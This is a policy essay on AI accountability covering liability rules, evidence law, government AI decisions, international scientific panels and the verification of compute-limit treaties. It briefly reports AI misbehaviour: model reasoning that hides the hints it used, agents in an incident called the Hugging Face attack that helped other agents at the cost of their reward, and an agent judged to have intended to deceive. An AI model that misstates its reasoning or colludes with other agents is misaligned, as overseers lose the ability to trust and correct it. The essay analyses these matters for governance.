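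The duty to disclose is weak when records have been deleted, because it covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. A developer that lawfully deleted its copy of the conversation can say it has nothing to hand over, and the parents would then depend on their own copy.

The directive wouldn't help the other victims in the earlier examples. A rejected job applicant has suffered no injury, property damage or loss of data. The Swedish production company isn't a private individual, and its footage was professional data. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive with disclosure rules for fault-based claims, but withdrew it in 2025.

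Victims may also have to wait for their national parliaments to write the directive into law, which member states must do by 9 December. If a country is late, a victim can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. The judge should interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as possible, and the victim may be able to sue the state for the delay, but that means a second lawsuit. Some delays wouldn't be surprising. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline for doing so, only eight member states had reportedly notified the Commission of their contact points for enforcing the AI Act.

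### American discovery and evidence from machines

An American family would usually get more of the developer's records but less help from presumptions. Once a federal lawsuit survives a motion to dismiss, each side can demand relevant material that isn't legally privileged, as long as the demand is proportionate to the needs of the case. Lawyers can also question engineers under oath before the trial. In November 2025, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Courts can issue protective orders that let only lawyers and experts see trade secrets.

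American judges don't normally presume that a product is defective just because it's complicated. If a company loses electronic evidence it should have kept for the case, a federal judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. But the judge can only tell the jury to assume the evidence was unfavourable to the company if the company intended to deprive the other side of it. Discovery is also expensive, and a family can't read 20 million conversations without software.

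A server log that lists a deletion records an event, and existing federal rules let a qualified person certify a copy of the log by matching its hash. An AI system that reads 1,300 transcripts and concludes that an agent "intended to deceive" does the work of an expert witness, but lawyers cannot cross-examine it.

Under the proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, a judge would apply the test for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness. The evidence would have to rest on sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The federal courts' rule-makers published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. Even if it passes every remaining stage, the rule can't take effect before December 2027.

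The rule would stop a party from avoiding scrutiny by leaving out the expert. One objection is that it might also encourage parties to do without experts by setting out a way to do so. The opposing side could challenge the software's reliability only if it could get the error rates or run the software on cases with known answers.

### When the government decides with AI

Someone who challenges a government decision in court usually relies on the administrative record, the file of evidence and reasons for the decision. When agencies use AI, they create a lot of material that these files weren't designed to hold. American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them high-impact, according to Caputo.

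Caputo proposes three changes to administrative law. Agencies would keep a "Model and System Dossier" on each AI system, covering its purpose, evaluations, monitoring and versions. A "material-model-change trigger" would specify when an update changes the rule that the system applies, and the agency would then have to follow the procedure for changing a rule. Judges, who once deferred to an agency's expertise, would practise "deference to audit", trusting the agency's use of AI because the agency had audited the system against set standards.

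Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to flag 5% of 100,000 claims for a fraud check. After an update, the model still flags 5,000 claims, but when staff run both versions on the same 100,000 claims, both flag only 3,000 of the same ones. The new version flags 2,000 claims that the old one did not. An agency that watched only the total would miss this change. The trigger should therefore be based on comparing decisions on the same cases, and the dossier has to include the old version so that someone can make the comparison.

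One argument for relying on audits is that agencies already spend too long on procedure. In Caputo's example, changing one number in an air pollution standard took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page preamble. One good evaluation of a benefits model could support thousands of decisions. But a system that an audit finds 98% accurate would still get 2,000 of 100,000 claims wrong, so judges shouldn't defer to the audit when one of those 2,000 people appeals. The audit can show that the system was fit to use, but the person appealing needs a separate review of the facts. Deference would also reward lenient auditors unless somebody checked their work.

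A language model can write a reason for every decision, but its stated reason may not be the real one. In 2025, Anthropic researchers put hints about the answer into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a fluent explanation remains weak evidence of what caused a decision. Caputo hopes research will eventually show whether a system relied only on legally relevant considerations, but calls this speculative.

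Agencies can test the decision itself. If a model refuses a claim and the stated reason is missing payslips, an investigator can run the claim again with only the claimant's postcode changed. If the refusal disappears, that suggests the postcode affected the decision, even though it wasn't the stated reason. Random variation can produce the same result, so the investigator has to run both versions many times.

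Officials can also check some reasons without knowing how the model reached them. If the reason is "Your income was €1,200 above the limit", an official can check it against the file and take responsibility for it. This kind of check works badly for discretionary judgements, such as whether a parent is a danger to a child, because no single fact settles them. An agency that can't find out what influenced the model has a good reason not to use it for such judgements.

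### Whether affected people can use the records

Governments can know a lot about their AI systems while the people affected know almost nothing. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agency's duty from a right that a person can invoke. Its title uses two Sanskrit terms from the economist Amartya Sen, for formal rules and for what those rules deliver to people. The paper sets out four questions to ask about any law or policy: who is affected, what harm officials track, where a person can complain, and who has authority to correct the result. A register of AI systems might answer the first two without helping someone who has lost a benefit to complain or get the decision corrected.

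A test of the framework in North Carolina drew on interviews with nine members of the state's AI council, five before and four after it published a roadmap in July 2026, and on 49 documents from 19 states, analysed with a model's help and human review. Duties that make the state's AI systems visible to the state itself were already in effect. One policy directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but specifies that it creates no enforceable right. Procedures for challenging and correcting AI decisions were still only advisory, though the roadmap gives each missing protection an owner and a date.

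The interviewees helped shape the policy, so the study can't show what happened to claimants. Some claimants may have ordinary rights of appeal that don't mention AI, but those rights are harder to use if people don't know that AI was involved. In 2024, federal guidance added notice, opt-outs, human review and appeals to agencies' existing duty to list their AI systems. Its replacement in April 2025 kept the lists, human oversight and appeals, but dropped notice and opt-outs. People can still appeal, but they may not know to complain about a model's error.

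The EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. The right covers high-risk systems, so people will struggle to use it before the rules for those systems begin in December 2027.

This gap between rules and remedies exists in most of the world. For the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), researchers gathered more than 68,000 data points on 135 countries, covering November 2023 to September 2025. They scored national policies on 17 indicators, used other indicators for civil society and local conditions, and deducted points where they found credible evidence that a government used AI in unacceptably risky ways.

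| Finding | Figure |
|---|---|
| Countries with some commitment to responsible AI | 126 of 135 |
| Average score | About 35 out of 100 |
| Cases with an active framework and evidence that the government carries it out | 55% (45% in the Global South) |
| Countries that require disclosure of the government's own algorithmic systems | Fewer than one in five |
| Countries with an independent oversight body | 28 of 135 |

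The average depends on how the index weights its indicators, so the separate findings are more useful. The standard for evidence of implementation is also low, since a government can have a budget and a plan without ever correcting a wrong decision. The figures may now overstate Europe's protections. The EU AI Act accounts for about two thirds of the enforceable protections that countries have gained since the first edition, but the data end ten months before the EU postponed most of the Act's high-risk duties.

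Governments often justify these systems by the time or money they save, and those claims need checking too. British government estimates of the savings and productivity benefits run as high as £45 billion a year (Parker 2026, *Measuring up*). The Ada Lovelace Institute, the research body where Parker works, examined studies behind such claims in a May 2026 briefing, also called *Measuring up*. Some researchers asked staff how much time AI had saved them but didn't let them answer that a task took longer. Others used AI to judge which jobs AI could do. Few included the lifetime cost of the technology, and few returned after a pilot to see what had happened.

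Markson (2026) reports in *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* that the institute wants studies to give ranges, combine several methods, and measure error rates and fairness as well as time. The briefing assesses other people's studies, so it doesn't show whether AI saves the British state money overall. The institute's own small study of social workers found that transcription tools might help, but some managers implied that any time saved might go into larger caseloads.

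Error rates matter for redress as well as for budgets. Suppose the benefits agency's model saves ten minutes on each of 100,000 claims, or about 16,700 hours in total, but wrongly refuses 2,000 more people than staff did before. If all 2,000 appeal and each appeal takes five hours, the agency loses 10,000 of the hours it saved. If only 200 appeal, because the others don't know they can or find the form too difficult, it loses 1,000. The agency's productivity figures look better in the second case only because 1,800 people didn't appeal and went without money they were legally entitled to.

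## Checking commitments between countries

A national regulator can demand a developer's logs, question its staff and fine it for lying. A foreign government can do none of these things, and it can't be sure the regulator is telling the truth. Suppose the United States and China each promise that nobody on their territory will train a model with more than 10^27 computing operations. A year later, an American agency certifies that every American developer has complied. The agency belongs to the government that made the promise, and that government could gain a great deal from a secret breach. The logs behind the certificate may be accurate, but Chinese officials can't tell whether someone faked them to deceive other countries. Brundage and colleagues designed their highest AI Assurance Level for this situation, in which each side expects the other to cheat.

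Verifying that a rival government has kept a promise is hard, because the rival controls the evidence and may want to hide it. Rival governments can still cooperate on easier tasks. Assessing published science together takes little trust, because anyone can read the studies. Accepting another country's test results takes more trust, because a foreign laboratory did the work.

### Shared scientific assessments

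After the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the British government commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair a regular review of research on advanced AI. Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety principles and procedures*, each nation at the summit nominated a member of an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers for the second edition, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report's printed list includes China but not the United States.

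The more than 30 writers have full discretion over the content, and the advisers can't overrule them. The writers summarise existing research and make no specific policy recommendations. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were among the reviewers, so they had a chance to correct mistakes, but the writers couldn't make the companies hand over unpublished tests.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Secretary-General recommends its 40 members after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and all must disclose any conflicts of interest. The panel also works from existing research. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and it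 may not cover military AI.

According to the Inquirer, three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the panel. The United States still complained that the selection was not transparent, and said it would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. The UN could answer the complaint about transparency by publishing the reviewers' reasons for choosing each member. It can't do much about the concern over authoritarian influence, because a panel that represents the whole world will include people from authoritarian countries.

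The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, warning that current safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The next annual report is due in time for a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027. Several new models will come out in between, so the panel also writes shorter briefs on urgent subjects.

The panel devoted the first of these, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, to the Hugging Face attack. It relied on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. It described approaches from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options, without recommending any. It also noted that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern, which is a good argument for sharing incident reports across borders.

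In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) accuse the panel of treating a company's poor security and oversight as a mystery about its models. They think ordinary corporate liability already gives governments enough reason to act, without relying on disputed claims about catastrophe. They also object to the panel's language, such as its description of agents that "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward to help other agents.

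The criticism is partly fair, although the panel did write that the agents' behaviour followed from "deliberate corporate choices". The emphasis on the agents over the managers may reflect the available evidence. METR could read 1,300 agent transcripts, but it had no management emails and wasn't allowed to examine how OpenAI handled the warnings.

Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it would be if they had different leaders. Both bodies can still help governments agree that a danger exists. Neither has inspectors or a right to see secret records, so they can't tell China whether an American company has broken a limit.

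### Accepting each other's tests

Chemicals regulators have accepted one another's tests since 1981, under a system run by the OECD. If a Japanese laboratory tests a pesticide by the agreed methods, and Japanese officials have checked the laboratory, a German regulator has to accept the data, though it can still ban the pesticide. This arrangement, called mutual recognition, saves each country from repeating the test and leaves it free to decide how much risk to tolerate.

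AI testers would need the same two things, a common method and a way to check the laboratories. The method would have to fix the questions, the number of attempts and the model's settings in advance. Laboratories could then practise on the same saved model. If two laboratories each ran 1,000 trials of a hacking task and reported success rates of 12% and 31%, the gap would be far too large to be chance. They would have to find the difference in their methods before either accepted the other's results.

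The ten-member international network of testing bodies has started running joint tests and producing common guidance, but it is voluntary and can't oblige a member to accept anyone's results. An Atlantic Council article proposes a wider federation of institutes that share test methods and report incidents in the same format. It compares this to the internet, where independent operators cooperate through shared technical standards with nobody in charge. Under the proposal, the institutes wouldn't wait for a political agreement, since technical staff can exchange methods while their governments disagree.

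The article also warns that tests from a handful of countries often don't show how a system performs elsewhere. Suppose American testers find that the health chatbot gives safe doses for children when asked in English. Kenya could reasonably accept that result and still test the chatbot in Swahili. Recognition should therefore cover only what the laboratory tested.

Mutual recognition works best between friendly countries, because a government could pressure its laboratory to favor the country's own companies. Rivals can avoid this problem when a developer publishes a model's weights, since each side can download the model and run the test itself. For a closed model, they would need a joint test in which both teams watch the same run.

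#### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China is building a separate forum for common standards. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote cooperation and global governance. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

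Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the agreement article by article. WAICO will try to align its members' rules and technical standards, match AI suppliers with buyers, and help members build expertise. It deals only with civilian AI. A council of all the members decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. The agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it. Magliveras mentions no power to inspect data centres or check whether members keep their promises. WAICO may therefore matter a good deal for common tests, but it can't yet verify anything.

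WAICO can also take money from companies and individuals if the council approves and the money doesn't distort its aims. A developer could therefore help pay for the body that chooses its tests. The council could reduce this risk by refusing money from any company whose products WAICO's standards cover.

A bigger danger is that WAICO and the older network will adopt different methods. A developer might then have to take two tests, and each group of countries could dismiss the other's results. Kenya belongs to both organisations and could propose that they start with one shared test.

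Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed an international forum led by Washington, which would set global standards and give access to the technology only to countries that follow them. Görgen (2026), in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, describes this as part of an American regime designed by the companies it would regulate. Görgen has advised a ministry in Brazil, a founder of WAICO, but the objection is still strong because neither Beijing nor Washington is likely to trust tests that the other controls.

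### Verifying a limit on training

Checking the promise about 10^27 operations takes more than a common test. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers three goals: finding the computers used for AI, showing that known computers aren't carrying out a large training run, and proving that the results of a model evaluation are authentic. It uses a limit on computing power as a substitute for a better rule, which might require countries to approve a safety case before anyone trained a dangerous model. Researchers don't understand AI safety well enough to say what that safety case should contain.

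*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of checks, which variously rely on features built into chips, separate monitoring devices, and people, including whistleblowers. A cheat who defeats one layer still has to get past the others. The table sorts the main methods by what governments could do now.

| Method | What it contributes | Ready in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
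| Declared data centres | A list of sites, chips and power supplies, against which inspectors can check everything else | Yes, if governments agree to exchange lists |
| Chip records | A comparison of the chips sold with the chips declared | Partly; makers know their first buyers, but resale and smuggling break the trail |
| Inspections | A count of chips, and a look at the cables and power meters | Yes for counting; governments would have to negotiate access |
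| Checks on computing workloads | Evidence of what the chips have been doing | No; the methods need research and trials against people who try to cheat |
| Intelligence | Signs of hidden sites, from satellite images, power use and purchases | Yes, but agencies dislike revealing how they know something |
| Whistleblowers | Names, places and documents | Partly; people can talk now, but a foreign government can rarely protect them |

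Workload checks need the most research because an inspector who sees 50,000 busy chips can't tell whether they are being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions.

1. During training, the developer saves a copy of the model every few hours and immediately gives the inspectors its hash.
2. The inspectors choose one of these intervals at random.
3. In a locked room with no outside connection, a computer repeats that part of the training from the saved copy, with the recorded data and code.
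4. The inspectors compare the result with the next saved copy.

Because of small rounding differences between chips, a rerun may not exactly match the original training even if the developer reported it honestly, so researchers must work out how large a difference to allow. The check covers only training that the developer discloses. If a country's declared sites hold 3 million chips and their records account for 95% of the chips' time, the missing 5% is equivalent to 150,000 chips running around the clock.

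Cryptography might eventually let a developer prove what its chips computed without letting anyone see the model. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that research on ZK-SNARKs, a leading method, has so far failed to hide the model's architecture, which developers guard closely. By one rough estimate, producing such a proof would take about 500,000 times as much computing as the work it proves.

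Inspectors can sometimes use simpler methods. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer customers' questions can work in small groups. A treaty could therefore restrict the cables between groups, and inspectors could check the cables by eye. This check would become less reliable if developers learned to train with slower connections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues more generally that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Relying on access would let governments start sooner, but they would have to allow foreign inspectors into data centers.

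### What random inspections can find

Suppose a country declares 1,000 data centres and inspectors visit 100 at random. If 10 sites are breaking the rules, the inspectors have a 90% chance of missing each one. The chance that they miss all 10 is about 0.9^10, or 35%, so they have about a 65% chance of visiting at least one.

| Who breaks the rules | Chance that 100 random inspections find a violation |
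|---|---|
| 10 of the 1,000 declared sites | 65% |
| The same 10, but inspectors recognise only half the violations they visit | 40% |
| 1 of the 1,000 declared sites | 10% |
| 10 undeclared sites | 0% |

To have a 95% chance of finding a violation among 1,000 sites, inspectors would need to visit about 260 if 10 sites had violations and 950 if only one did. A government needs only one site to train one secret model, and it may need only 90 days. Inspectors who visited 100 new sites every quarter would take two and a half years to see them all.

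Intelligence and whistleblowers improve these odds by helping inspectors decide where to look. Suppose satellite images and electricity records narrow the search for a single violating site to 150 sites, with an 80% chance that it is among them. If the inspectors use their 100 visits on those sites, they have a 53% chance of visiting the violating one.

False alarms would also be a problem. If inspectors wrongly suspect 1% of honest sites, 100 visits will produce about one false alarm on average. With 10 violators among the 1,000 sites, the same visits will also reach about one violator. An accusation would then be as likely to be wrong as right, even if the inspectors recognised every violation. A treaty therefore needs a private procedure for a second visit before anyone accuses a nuclear power of cheating.

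Inspectors won't find an undeclared site by visiting declared ones, so chip records matter. Suppose an agreement forbids a run of 10^27 operations, and a chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second. Finishing the run in 90 days would take about 129,000 chips, which would draw roughly 260 megawatts at 2 kilowatts each, including cooling. If manufacturers have sold 5 million chips to a country that declares 4.85 million, the missing 150,000 would be enough for the run. But those chips may instead have broken down, left the country or been put in storage, so inspectors would have to ask the country to account for them.

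Military sites are an obvious place to hide forbidden training runs. The UN panel and WAICO both leave out military AI, which made it easier for governments to agree to them. If a treaty limiting training made the same exception, a government could move a run forbidden elsewhere to an air force base without breaking the treaty.

### What nuclear safeguards show

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether a country's nuclear declarations are correct and complete. A declaration is correct if the declared material is where the country says it is, and complete if the country has left nothing out. Random visits to declared data centres can test only whether a declaration is correct.

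Before 1991 the IAEA concentrated on nuclear material that countries had declared. After the Gulf War, its inspectors discovered that Iraq had a secret programme to enrich uranium. The agency responded by approving the Additional Protocol in 1997, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it and lets them take environmental samples. An AI treaty could include a right to visit suspected sites from the beginning, rather than adding one after a violation is discovered.

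Inspectors can detect a violation but can't force a country to stop, as North Korea showed. In 1992, IAEA samples suggested that the country had produced more plutonium than it admitted. It refused a special inspection of two suspected sites the next year, and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments couldn't agree on a response that stopped the programme.

The comparison with AI works best for equipment, because large-scale training, like uranium enrichment, needs specialised machines that few companies can make, as well as large buildings and plenty of power. Uranium and plutonium also leave physical traces, which helped the IAEA reconstruct what North Korea had done years earlier. By contrast, a chip that trained a forbidden model last month looks the same as one that served customers. Someone can also copy the finished model onto a few drives and carry it out of the building, so inspectors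 who arrive after the training run may find nothing to seize.

IAEA safeguards are also weak evidence of whether great powers will inspect each other. The United States and China have nuclear weapons, and under the Non-Proliferation Treaty they accept safeguards only voluntarily. New START, an arms treaty between the United States and Russia, is a closer precedent. Each side gave its missiles and bombers identification numbers and could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The treaty worked for years between rivals, but inspectors can count missiles much more easily than computing operations.

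### Whether to begin now

Governments can start learning to verify commitments before they can do it perfectly. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the treaty didn't come into force until 1990. In 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. The United States and China could try something similar by letting inspectors count the chips in one ordinary data centre in each country. If they couldn't agree on the count, they would find out before anything important depended on it.

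Some Chinese institutions have shown interest in such checks. Researchers in Beijing and Cambridge led the World Internet Conference report, and people from Baidu, Huawei and Alibaba Cloud contributed. It calls for countries to coordinate verification so they can check, compare and track safety commitments over time. The report doesn't represent the Chinese government's position or cover military AI, but it would give negotiators a starting point.

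The main objection to inspections is that they would expose secrets. A foreign inspector might learn how a company connects its chips, where its security is weak or which buildings an enemy should bomb. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspected plant may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers. Those measures are of limited use in AI inspections, because the inspectors need to see the computers.

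Monitoring devices could reduce the number of people who have to go inside a data centre, but each side would suspect the other of tampering with them. To address this, the host country could build 20 identical devices and let the inspectors choose 10 to take home and dismantle. The other 10 would go into the data centre. If the host has rigged five of the 20, the chance that the inspectors miss all five is under 2%, provided they can recognise a rigged device. This wouldn't protect against a fault that neither side knows about, which a third country might use to spy on both.

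Some Americans may prefer to do without a treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concedes that one might be unnecessary if strong export controls on chips and very strong security for model weights preserved the American lead. That approach would keep Chinese inspectors out of American data centres, but American developers could still build something dangerous by mistake, and China would have no reason to limit itself.

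The hardest objection to answer is that better training methods weaken any limit based on computing power. If they cut the computing needed for a given ability to a sixth every year, a developer could match today's 10^27-operation model in two years with a thirty-sixth of the computing. That would take about 3,600 chips and 7 megawatts, which a government could hide in an ordinary factory. Those chips would also be less than 0.1% of the 5 million in the example, far too few for anyone to notice them missing from the records.

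Bengio and colleagues add that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power when it answers. A limit on initial training would not cover these techniques. Negotiators could count later training towards the limit too, but counting the computing power used for every answer would restrict ordinary use.

The two governments could also lower the limit as methods improve, but they would have to agree on each change, and a lower limit would bring more universities and small companies under inspection. A fixed limit would still slow down the largest developers, since more computing power usually helps even those with better methods. But at a sixfold improvement each year, the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of ten in about 15 months. If the treaty allowed revisions only every five years, the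 limit would restrict the wrong models for most of that time.
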